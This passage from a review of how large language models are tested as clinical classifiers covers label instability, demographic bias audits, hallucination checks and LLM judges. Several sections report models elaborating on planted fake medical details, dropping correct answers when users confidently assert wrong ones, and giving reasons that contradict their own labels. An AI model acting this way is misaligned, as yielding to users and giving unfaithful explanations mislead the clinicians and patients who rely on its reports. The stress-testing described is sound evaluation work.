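The effect of newer models is clearest in the comparison with clinicians, because every model read the same transcripts. Without definitions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.70 and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.62. Both models were right for 83% of symptoms in the depression interview. GPT-4o-mini fell behind mostly in the schizophrenia interview, where it scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.55. On the patient messages, Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, had an F1 score of 0.91 and beat o1. A stronger model seems to help most when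 the symptoms are hard to recognise, and little when the patient names them.

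## Experiments that change the wording or the patient's identity

Testing a model on real patients measures how often it is right, but doesn't identify which part of the input produced a label. To find out, researchers write two versions of a case that have the same clinical facts but differ in something that should not matter, such as the wording or the patient's race. They then count how many labels change.

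*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a simple form of this design, in which researchers add one phrase, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", to an emergency case that contains no social information. The symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stay the same, so any difference in the model's label comes from the added phrase or from chance.

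### Flip rates and chance

The flip rate is the share of cases whose label changes between two versions. For more than two versions, *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) calculates a rate for each case and then averages over the cases:

flip rate = 1 − (versions that give the most common label / all versions)

If a model labels four of five versions of a case "depressed" and the fifth something else, the flip rate for that case is 0.2. Some papers instead count a case as flipped if any version differs, so this case would score 1. The second rate tends to rise as researchers add versions, so flip rates from different papers may not be comparable.

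Some labels change even when the prompt does not. Suppose a model labels 100 transcripts. Its labels for 80 of them never change, but for each of the other 20 it picks "depressed" or "not depressed" at random with equal probability. If a researcher runs the same prompts twice, about 10 labels will differ. A 10% flip rate after changing every patient from male to female would therefore be no higher than the flip rate from rerunning the original prompts.

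The flip rate can also miss a real effect. Suppose the word "female" raises the chance of "depressed" from 50% to 70% in the 20 undecided transcripts. The chance that the two versions of a transcript get different labels is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, so the flip rate is still 10%. But the model now labels an average of 14 of the 20 "depressed", up from 10.

One run of each version can't show that changing the wording or the patient's identity caused a gap of 4, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time. Averaging 25 runs of each version makes the chance variation five times smaller, so a gap of 4 would be hard to attribute to chance. Researchers therefore need to run each version repeatedly and record which way the labels moved.

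In *Compared to What?* (2026), swapping the patient's gender in 919 examination cases changed about 15% of answers, and harmless changes to the text had a comparable effect. Without the test of harmless changes, an auditor might have attributed every changed answer to gender. The emergency triage audit in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) measures this background rate of change directly. It also excludes pregnancy, prostate disease and other conditions for which changing the patient's sex would make no sense.

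### The same prompt, run again

At a temperature of zero, a model is supposed to choose the most likely token every time, but cloud services can still return different outputs. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains that graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend on the order of the additions. A tiny difference in the total can change one token, which may change the rest of the output. Some newer models do not accept a temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected it when the researchers used the model through Amazon's cloud service.

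*A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports three runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43 video clips at a temperature of zero. The share of clips that got different labels across the runs was 16.3% with the zero-shot prompt and 37.2% with one of the prompts that included example videos.

The researchers also sent Gemini 2.5 Pro the same request five times, with four example videos in the prompt. Its sensitivity ranged from 58.3% to 75.0% and its accuracy from 69.8% to 76.7%. These figures imply that 12 of the 43 clips were positive, so always answering "no" would have been 72.1% accurate. Two runs were more accurate than that, two were less accurate and one matched it, so the comparison with always answering "no" depended on the run.

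Average scores can stay stable while individual answers change. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks such as predicting a patient's next diagnoses. The overall F1 score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but the model gave the same set of answers in all five runs for only 30–75% of questions, depending on the test and how it received the evidence. Some questions require a list of diagnoses, which can vary in more ways than a single label.

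A model can give the same label each time it runs a prompt but cite different passages as evidence. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes 70 prompts about medical-device documents, each run five times on 14 model deployments. In 12 of the 14 deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the label did, up to three times as many.

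### Accuracy and stability in reasoning models

Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer, which gives their outputs more chances to diverge. *Can Reasoning LLMs Enhance Clinical Document Classification?* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025) compared four reasoning models with four other models on 3,000 hospital discharge summaries. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a summary contained a particular diagnosis code, and the correct answer was "yes" for half of the summaries. The researchers ran every model three times.

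| Model | Reasons first | Accuracy | Same label in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | No | 69.8% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Yes | 73.8% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 71.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 63.8% | 88.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 71.4% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | Yes | 65.2% | 78.1% |

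The reasoning models averaged 71% accuracy and 84% consistency, compared with 68% and 91% for the non-reasoning models. DeepSeek's and Google's reasoning models were 3 to 4 points more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts but about 12 points less consistent. OpenAI's reasoning model, o3-mini, beat GPT-4o mini on both measures. Qwen QwQ 32B was the least consistent of all the models and less accurate than all but GPT-4o mini.

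High consistency isn't necessarily a merit, since a program that always answered "no" would be perfectly consistent and right half the time. GPT-4o mini's F1 score of 0.47 suggests that it tended to answer "no". The models also had less to reason about than they would with a real summary, because software had first reduced each document to a list of standard medical terms.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, most of the newer models usually gave the same answer in all ten runs, so a current reasoning model may be much more stable on some tasks.

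### Irrelevant details, rewording and option order

In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, Subedi (2025) tested whether irrelevant details could change a diagnosis. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer in four of ten cases and GPT-4o in three. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 40% rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

Subedi ran each version of these cases only once, but chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. Another part of the study used 52 cases, each in four versions with altered demographics or wording, and ran every version three times. Both models were completely consistent across those repeated runs.

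A better objection is that some of the added details may have been relevant. In the paper's illustration, the altered version adds that a woman with signs of a heart attack collects vintage teacups and worries about missing a yoga class. But it also replaces the high cholesterol in her medical history with her belief that cholesterol is a myth. Another addition compares chest pain to a balloon popping, which a doctor might reasonably take as a description of the pain.

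The answers were perfectly consistent across demographic versions, so the experiment also found no evidence of bias. Many of the cases included test results that pointed to a diagnosis, which left little room for the patient's identity to affect the answer.

Models can also repeat a mistake when the wording changes. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Gemma 2, a small Google model, on 200 medical examination questions in five prompt styles. Gemma 2 chose the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 questions (38.5%).

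One possible cause of such errors is a preference for options in certain positions, which the paper notes a small model could inherit from the larger model that trained it. Repetition and paraphrase would not reveal this preference. If a model always chose the first of two options, its flip rate would be zero on both tests but 100% when a researcher reversed the options. A label that is determined by an option's position is an arbitrary guess, and detecting it takes one extra run per case.

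### Race and sex in ambiguous eating-disorder cases

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest effects of identity on diagnosis. The researchers wrote 1,152 short cases. Half clearly described anorexia nervosa, while the other half could also suggest depression or another eating disorder. The opening lines gave the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age group, income, command of English and type of area.

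Ten models had to name a single diagnosis. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, but no GPT-5 or Gemini model. In the clear cases, they diagnosed anorexia almost every time, regardless of the patient's identity. The table gives the combined results for the ambiguous cases.

| Patient | Labelled anorexia | Labelled depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
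| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine (Latino or Latina) | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | About 15% |
| Male | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Female | 17.5% | 37.4% |

(The paper does not list the depression rate for Asian patients, but it follows from the others.)

McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio (6.09). The diagnosis rates were 62% for Black patients and 24.8% for White patients, a 2.5-fold difference. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients, with odds ratios from 2.69 to 11.72.

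Income had a smaller effect. The models diagnosed anorexia in 20.1% of low-income patients and 27.2% of high-income patients, and depression in 46.1% and 40.4%, respectively.

Random variation cannot explain the gaps between racial groups. The researchers ran each prompt only once, at a temperature of 0.1, but they later repeated 192 cases with eight of the models at two temperature settings, and 97.5% of the diagnoses agreed. Half of those cases were ambiguous, and even if every disagreement was among them, only 5% of their diagnoses would have changed.

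The breakdown by sex makes the result harder to interpret. White women received no depression labels in 720 answers, so White men must have received them about half the time. Among men, Black patients had lower odds of a depression label than White patients (odds ratio 0.48). The higher overall rate for Black patients therefore came entirely from Black women, roughly nine in ten of whom must have received the label.

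Ten models that otherwise agreed only moderately (kappa 0.41) are unlikely to agree on exactly zero by chance. The models may share a strong stereotype, but a fault in the cases could have the same effect. The paper's examples of ambiguous text include a patient who denies any preoccupation with food and phrases about patients worrying about weight gain. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, but if such text was nevertheless unevenly spread across groups, it would create false differences. It would be worth checking the published cases for this before relying on the exact figures.

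Prevalence cannot justify the effect of sex, because anorexia and depression are both more common among women, yet the models gave both labels more often to men. For race, the study does not show how large a shift would have been justified, because the ambiguous cases had no correct diagnosis and the researchers did not compare the labels with disease rates. But prevalence would have to differ greatly to justify a rise from 25% to 71% on the same symptoms.

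### Other psychiatric and emergency cases

Another psychiatric experiment, *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya et al., 2025), found that the patient's race had almost no effect on diagnosis. The researchers gave ten cases to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a medical version of Llama 3. Each case had a version that did not indicate race, one that implied the patient was African American and one that stated it. Two psychologists scored the 120 outputs.

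The models showed minimal bias in their diagnoses, but they often proposed inferior treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. The study used only one output per model and version, so it could have missed modest changes in diagnosis.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues reported the largest effects on emergency recommendations in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million responses. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

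*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that models recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. UCSF CODEX reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. Higher rates of mental illness in a group might justify asking about it more often, but emergency cases with no recorded outcome cannot show how much more often would be justified.

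A later experiment, with some of the same researchers, found effects in the opposite direction. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 emergency cases of dizziness. Each case had one neutral version and 33 with a description of the patient. Each model answered five yes-or-no questions about every version ten times, for a total of 2.04 million responses.

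In diagnostically ambiguous cases, the models recommended mental health referral less often for Black transgender women (by 12.2 percentage points) and homeless people (by 7.7 points) than for patients whose identity wasn't described. They recommended a brain scan slightly more often for low-income patients, by 4.0 points. The two studies used different cases and models, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that an audit of one complaint may not predict even the direction of bias in another.

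*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* evaluated three Chinese models and also found that bias varied by task. Alibaba's Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients, and it suggested that women had less need for pain medication. Insurance might affect where a patient can be treated, but it has little bearing on what disease the patient has.

### A history of trauma

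Details other than identity can also distract from the symptoms. Clinicians sometimes focus on a patient's past trauma and overlook the condition that brought the patient in, an error called diagnostic overshadowing. Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 for this error in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*.

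One case described obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and the other described substance use disorder. Some versions added a car accident or a sexual assault that happened after the symptoms began. None included enough information to diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Each model answered each set of cases 20 times, rating the likelihood of several diagnoses from 1 to 7 and then choosing one.

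Adding trauma to the cases raised the models' average PTSD ratings by 2.33 to 5.00 points. Gemini's rating rose from 1 to 6 in both cases when they included a sexual assault. Ratings for the correct diagnosis stayed between 6.28 and 7. When the models had to choose one diagnosis, three were right every time. Llama sometimes chose PTSD, but only for patients with OCD who had been sexually assaulted.

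Some increase in the rating is justified, because nobody can have PTSD without a traumatic event. But most people who experience trauma do not develop PTSD, and these cases did not describe the necessary symptoms. This makes it easier to tell a justified shift from an excessive one than in most identity swaps. A screening program that flagged every rating of 5 or more would have wrongly flagged many of these patients, even though the models mostly chose the correct diagnosis.

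The researchers compared the models with 232 mental health professionals who had seen the same cases. For the OCD case with sexual assault, the professionals gave PTSD an average rating of 5.78 and the models gave it 5.65. The professionals rated OCD lower, at 5.86 compared with 6.79. They were also significantly less accurate at choosing the correct diagnosis for the OCD case when trauma was present.

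### Depression in three languages

Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, looked for demographic effects in real speech. People in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam talked about something they were looking forward to, and the label was whether they scored 10 or higher on a depression questionnaire. The transcripts averaged only about 30 words.

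The researchers changed which people were in the dataset, balancing it by age, sex or both, rather than swapping any person's identity. They then measured how well seven language models performed. The models were mostly old or small, including BERT and GPT-2. A small trained classifier, not the language models themselves, assigned the labels using the models' embeddings.

Balancing by sex alone made no significant difference for any of the seven models, and balancing by age alone made a significant difference for only one. Balancing by both made a significant difference for six, usually lowering the score. For Google's Flan-T5, balancing by age raised balanced accuracy on English from 62.8% to 75.0% but lowered it on Spanish from 71.2% to 50.0%.

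Each experiment used 208 transcripts and kept 15% (about 31) for testing, so one transcript could move the result by roughly 3 points. The study also can't separate bias in a language model from real differences in how groups talk, or from the trained classifier's errors. It gives little indication of how a current LLM would label these people directly.

### Exaggerated disease patterns

A model that has learned a real difference in prevalence between groups may still exaggerate it. In 2024, Zack, Lehman and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 to write typical cases of 18 conditions and comparing the patients' demographics with US statistics. For 12 of the conditions, at least one racial group's share of the patients was off by more than 20 percentage points.

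*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 36,000 cases from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The errors exceeded 20 points for 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and for 16 with DeepSeek-R1. Both models overrepresented Black patients in cases of conditions such as sarcoidosis and high blood pressure. In a small sample of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 described diseases as "more prevalent in" certain groups without citing figures.

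A model asked to write a case may describe a typical patient without estimating the share of patients in each group. But Bayes' rule shows how large the error would be if the model used the same proportions to make a diagnosis. Suppose 40% of people with a disease are Black and the model behaves as if 60% are. The odds that a patient with the disease is Black rise from 0.4/0.6 to 0.6/0.4, so the model overstates Black people's risk of the disease, relative to other people's, by a factor of 2.25. Docking and colleagues did not test whether such errors carry over to diagnosis.

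### Removing the patient's details

The simplest remedy is to delete the patient's demographic details before giving the case to the model. In Vohra's experiment with missing images, Claude did not diagnose any moles when the prompt left out the patient's description. But that description was almost the only information the model had about the patient, and in a complete case the same details may be clinically useful.

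*EQUITRIAGE* includes a version of each case that removes the name and gender but keeps the age. Age can legitimately determine a label. On the CHADS₂ stroke score, for instance, a patient with high blood pressure and no other risk factors is at high risk only from the age of 75, so a classifier can't determine the label without the age.

Deleting a patient's sex can also cause errors. In the earlier example of a practice where depression is twice as common among women as among men, the same transcript gave a 58% probability of depression for a woman and 39% for a man. If the practice has equal numbers of men and women, a classifier that doesn't know the patient's sex calculates just under 50% for everyone with that transcript and returns "not depressed". Among 100 women with such transcripts, it misses all 58 who have depression. A classifier that knew their sex would label all 100 "depressed",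 which would be wrong for 42 of them.

Deleting explicit mentions of a patient's identity from a transcript may not remove the bias, because other details, such as a husband, a pregnancy or a church, can still reveal who the patient is. In the experiment by Bouguettaya and colleagues, the models often proposed worse treatment even when the case only implied the patient's race.

Other remedies leave the patient's details in place. Omar, Soffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF CODEX. Tessler and colleagues found that differences between groups shrank when cases contained clearer diagnostic information. In the anorexia cases, too, identity made almost no difference when the symptoms were clear. Collecting the missing clinical facts may therefore reduce bias without hiding anything relevant about the patient, but somebody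 has to ask for them.

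## Checks for invented labels, symptoms and reasons

A classifier that returns only the word "depressed" cannot invent a symptom. The label may be wrong or a guess, but it contains no claim that a reader can check against the transcript. A reader can detect hallucination when the label is not on the permitted list, or when the model also writes a summary or a reason. The table shows four forms of hallucination, using the transcript of the patient who slept badly and stopped going to choir.

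| Form | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Off-list label | "Burnout", when the options are "depressed" and "not depressed" | Compare the output with the list |
| Finding absent from the input | "The patient feels hopeless most days" | Look for each stated finding in the transcript |
| Acceptance of a planted false detail | A tester adds a fictitious blood test, and the model interprets the result | Plant details known to be false and read the output for them |
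| Reason that does not support or produce the label | "Depressed", followed by "there is no sign of depression" | Compare the reason with the label, then remove the cited evidence and run the model again |

### Labels outside the permitted list

In *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying*, Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers to sort social media posts into ten categories, including anxiety, stress, suicide and four kinds of cyberbullying. They also prompted GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to do this without examples. About 31.6% of the LLM's answers matched no valid category, even after the researchers tried to map its wording to the list. They left those answers out of its score.

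They report that their best trained classifier, MentalBERT, beat the LLM, but give no figure for the LLM. If the LLM had been right on 90% of the answers that remained, its published accuracy would have been 90%, close to MentalBERT's 92%. But only 62% of all the posts (0.684 × 0.90) would have received a correct label.

The distortion can be larger in a rare category. Only 20 of the 6,000 test posts belonged to "personality disorder". If the LLM gave off-list answers for 15 of these and labelled the other five correctly, its sensitivity for the category would be 25%, but excluding the 15 would raise it to 100%. The paper's main measure, macro F1, gives every category equal weight, so those 20 posts count as much towards the score as the 2,557 labelled "suicide".

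Leaving out unmatched answers usually makes a model look more accurate than it is, because posts that fit no category neatly are probably harder than average. It can also exclude correct answers. "Depression" was not one of the ten categories, so a model that gave this answer for a despairing post may have understood the post well. The paper does not list the unmatched answers, so readers cannot tell how many were near misses, refusals or invented labels.

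A safer method is to count unmatched answers as errors and report their number separately. *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of models that read medical images, used a second LLM to extract the chosen option from badly formatted answers, and marked an answer wrong if the LLM could not find one. Forcing the classifier to pick from the list would prevent off-list labels, but it could still guess.

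### Findings that are not in the input

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. If a model reports hopelessness, the hallucination is intrinsic if the patient denied feeling hopeless and extrinsic if nobody mentioned it. A reviewer can confirm the intrinsic hallucination from one sentence in the transcript, but has to read the whole transcript to confirm the extrinsic one.

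Studies differ on what counts as a hallucination. A rubric in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) requires each relevant claim to be an exact quotation or faithful paraphrase of the input. It also counts false medical statements as hallucinations. A checklist in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), written for a dental hygiene coach, covers invented history, symptoms and measurements but exempts general clinical knowledge. The sentence "poor sleep is common in depression" would pass that checklist, but a strict reader of the rubric might flag it because the transcript doesn't contain it. Hallucination rates from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

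Tests of automatic detectors can also be too easy. *MedFabric* (2026) argues that existing datasets pair true statements written by people with false ones written by LLMs, so a detector can succeed by recognising the writing style. Many tests also supply the passage needed to check each claim, whereas a system in real use has to find it and often retrieves the wrong one. This second problem matters less for a short transcript, which contains everything the patient said, than for a record of several hundred pages or a claim about medicine in general.

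### False details planted in the prompt

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and gave them to six LLMs. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives the example of a blood test called "serum neurostatin". The models produced 5,400 outputs, and the researchers counted an output as a hallucination if it elaborated on the false detail.

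Some of the same researchers later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). The GPT-5 rates in the table come from a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI.

| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better with it. GPT-5 seems able to recognise most of the fabricated details, but often doesn't question them unless the prompt tells it to. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* found similarly that models complied with illogical medical requests despite having the knowledge to challenge them. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly help the six earlier models.

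These rates don't measure how often the models gave wrong labels. A model can discuss a fictitious blood test and still give the right diagnosis from the rest of the case. Only what the model adds, such as an explanation of what a high result means, is a hallucination in the narrow sense, because the test result itself was in the prompt. Every vignette contained a fabrication, so the rates also don't measure how often the warning would make a model reject a rare but genuine test.

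Researchers can test a model for hallucination by asking it about fictitious names, because they know that any explanation of one is unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used fictitious names in 45 of 100 questions about orthodontics. They also graded each hallucination by severity, because an invented treatment protocol could do more harm than an invented citation.

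False information in a real record is more likely to look ordinary. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie* describes a February 2026 study that tested nine models on real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added. More than half of the models accepted at least some of the fabricated recommendations, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* (2026). One of these recommendations was cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. A model with enough medical knowledge could reject that advice, but it could not detect a plausible blood count copied from another patient's file, so somebody would have to check the original result.

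A false opinion can change the label directly. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026) summarises a test in which users confidently asserted a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, abandoned a correct answer in 46% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. Users who presented themselves as senior doctors were the most persuasive. A classifier may therefore repeat a mistaken diagnosis from a referral letter.

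### Correct diagnoses without the lesion

A model can also name the right disease without recognising the abnormality that should support the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models with separate questions about lesions and diagnoses. Twelve models scored higher on diagnosis, a pattern the researchers call "overdiagnosis without understanding". The gap was often small. For example, o3 scored 48% on diagnosis and 41% on lesions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54% on diagnosis and 52% on lesions. The other seven models scored higher on lesions.

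The researchers digitally erased lesions from some of the CT scans and tested whether the models could tell what was missing. OpenAI's o3 scored 19% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16%, both worse than random guessing. On CT diagnosis, the same models scored 52% and 71%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn to connect a scan's overall appearance with a diagnosis, because the reports they train on often state the disease without describing where the lesion is.

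In this part of the test, each image came with only one question, so a model's lesion and diagnosis scores come from different images. Comparing the scores therefore cannot show that any particular correct diagnosis lacked visual support. That would require asking both questions about the same scan and counting the cases in which the model gets the diagnosis right and the lesion wrong. Noticing an erased lesion is also an unusual task, and a model that fails it might still recognise lesions that are present.

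### Reasons that contradict the label

Zhang, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2023) found a more obvious mismatch in an early study, *Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification and Unexpected Misalignment*. They asked GPT-4 whether hospital discharge summaries showed mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia. In one output, GPT-4 answered "Yes" and then explained that the summary indicated no symptoms of the condition.

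The researchers tried five prompts on 87 summaries. Two of the prompts each produced 10 answers (11.5%) that said "Yes" but gave reasoning that implied "No". Another prompt produced no such contradictions. In a second test, on 188 summaries from patients with and without metastatic cancer, the contradiction rate ranged from 1.6% to 9.6%.

In the published examples, GPT-4 answered "Yes" or "No" before giving its reason, which partly explains how the two could disagree. The written reason could not have produced the label, and nothing forced it to match the label.

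When Zhang and colleagues changed the labels to match the reasoning, the F1 score for one cancer prompt rose from 0.55 to 0.80. For cognitive impairment, the average over the five prompts rose from 0.78 to 0.84. GPT-4 had averaged 0.86 on the same task when the prompts did not ask for reasons, so asking for them seems to have made the labels worse. Correcting the contradictions recovered most of the loss. Only 27 of the 87 patients had cognitive impairment, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

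Newer models can still give contradictory answers. In Vohra's 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 often entered "melanoma" as the diagnosis while stating in the same answer that it had no image.

If a model writes its reason before the label, the reason can influence the label, but it may not. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (2026) notes that a clinician reading an explanation cannot tell whether it describes how the model reached its answer or is a justification made up afterwards. One check is to delete the evidence the reason cites and run the model again. If the label stays the same, the model may not have needed that evidence, or it may have found enough support elsewhere in the record, so one deletion rarely settles the question.

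### Invented and missing content in mental health advice

Two studies from April 2026 measured hallucinations in chatbot answers to mental health questions. Both tested advice, not classification, so their rates do not apply directly to diagnostic labels. The studies are still useful because people checked a large number of answers.

Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, generated 2,075 questions by combining a topic, a situation, a tone and sometimes details about the user. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, answered them. Three annotators found hallucinations, meaning incorrect or fabricated clinical content, in 6.5% of answers and omissions of important information in 13.2%. The table shows six of the ten topics.

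| Topic | Questions | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Finding professional care | 155 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Administrative and legal concerns | 98 | 0% | 6.1% |

Answers about suicide and other crises contained relatively few false statements, but more than a third left out something important, such as a crisis line. Checking only for hallucinations would have made this topic look like one of the safer ones. A classifier makes a similar omission when its reason accurately lists every sign of depression but leaves out the patient's recent thyroid result.

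The researchers looked for features of a question that led to failures by matching failed answers with successful ones on three of the four elements and comparing the remaining one. Only the description of the situation differed significantly. It was longer (21.9 words compared with 17.1) and harder to read in questions that led to hallucinations. Omissions were also more common when the description was long, complex or unclear about whom a pronoun referred to. The abstract lists tone as a risk factor too, but it had no significant effect in the matched comparison.

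It found no effect of the user's background either, but this is weak evidence that the model was unbiased. Only 1.9% of the questions, about 39, identified the user as a woman, and other details were similarly rare. At the overall hallucination rate, 39 questions would produce two or three hallucinations, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

The researchers also had GPT-4o compare failed questions with very similar ones that had succeeded. It rated ambiguity and missing clinical details as the most serious problems in the questions that led to hallucinations. One failed question was "How long does depression last?", which didn't specify whose depression or whether it meant a single episode. This fits the idea that models fill gaps with invented content, but the explanation comes from an LLM, and only 61 of the 134 hallucination cases had a close enough match to compare.

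### LLMs as hallucination judges

Checking thousands of explanations by hand is expensive, so researchers often ask another LLM to do it. The other April study, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026), compared LLM judges with human consensus. Annotators had found hallucinations in 87 of 4,418 chatbot answers, or 2%.

| Judge | Share of hallucinations found | Share of its alarms that were correct |
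|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 14.6% |
| o3 | 7.6% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 missed about five out of six hallucinations, yet its accuracy was 93.6%. A judge that approved every answer would have scored higher. Only the middle column is safe to compare across judges, because the share of test cases with hallucinations seems to have varied. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy of 54.6% implies that half of its test cases contained hallucinations, while the figures for GPT-5 and o3 imply about 4%.

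The judges found more of the omissions but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 detected 72% of the omissions, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

Hussain and colleagues got better results by having an LLM score each answer on narrower questions, such as whether it named something that might not exist, and training a classifier on those scores. The classifier found 67% of hallucinations, and 77% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. However, the researchers used balanced samples, in which hallucinations are far more common than in practice. If 20 of 1,000 answers were hallucinations, the classifier would flag about 13 of them along with about 200 sound answers, so only 6% of the flagged answers would be hallucinations.

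Much of its success may also have come from style. A classifier that used only simple text statistics, such as length, punctuation and hedging words, had an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the full method. This resembles the shortcut that *MedFabric* describes.

People found the task difficult too. Individual annotators had an average F1 score of 0.54 against the consensus, even after the researchers excluded those who scored below 0.2. Licensed mental health providers averaged 0.43, and members of the public averaged 0.67. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what counts as a hallucination.

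Checking a classifier's reason should be easier than checking medical advice in one respect, because the judge only has to find the reported symptom in the transcript, without having to assess whether a medical claim is true. This advantage should be measured on explanations of real labels, with the judge's missed hallucinations and false alarms reported separately.

### What a reviewer can verify

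A persuasive explanation is weak evidence if the model writes equally persuasive ones for its mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time and gives a convincing reason for 95% of its correct labels and 90% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing reason, a reviewer should raise the probability that the label is correct only from 70% to

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 71%

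The percentages are invented, but the problem does occur. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* (Gjunkshi, Gjunkshi and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on ten examination cases and found that some wrong diagnoses came with detailed, plausible accounts of the disease. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

Specific claims are more useful because a reviewer can check them against the record. If the prompt asks for exact quotations, a program can search the record for each one and flag any it cannot find. A person should then read the surrounding text, since "feels hopeless" might describe the patient's sister or follow the word "never". The reviewer should also check dates, because a low mood recorded three years ago does not show that the patient has been depressed for the past two weeks. For a test result, the reviewer should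 confirm the value, unit and date, and that the sample came from this patient.

A reason can pass all of these checks and still not justify the label. For the choir transcript, a model could answer "depressed" and support it with accurate quotations that cover too few of the required symptoms. The reviewer therefore also has to compare the verified evidence with the label's definition and look for evidence against the label in the record.

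## Trials of retrieved text and expert decision rules

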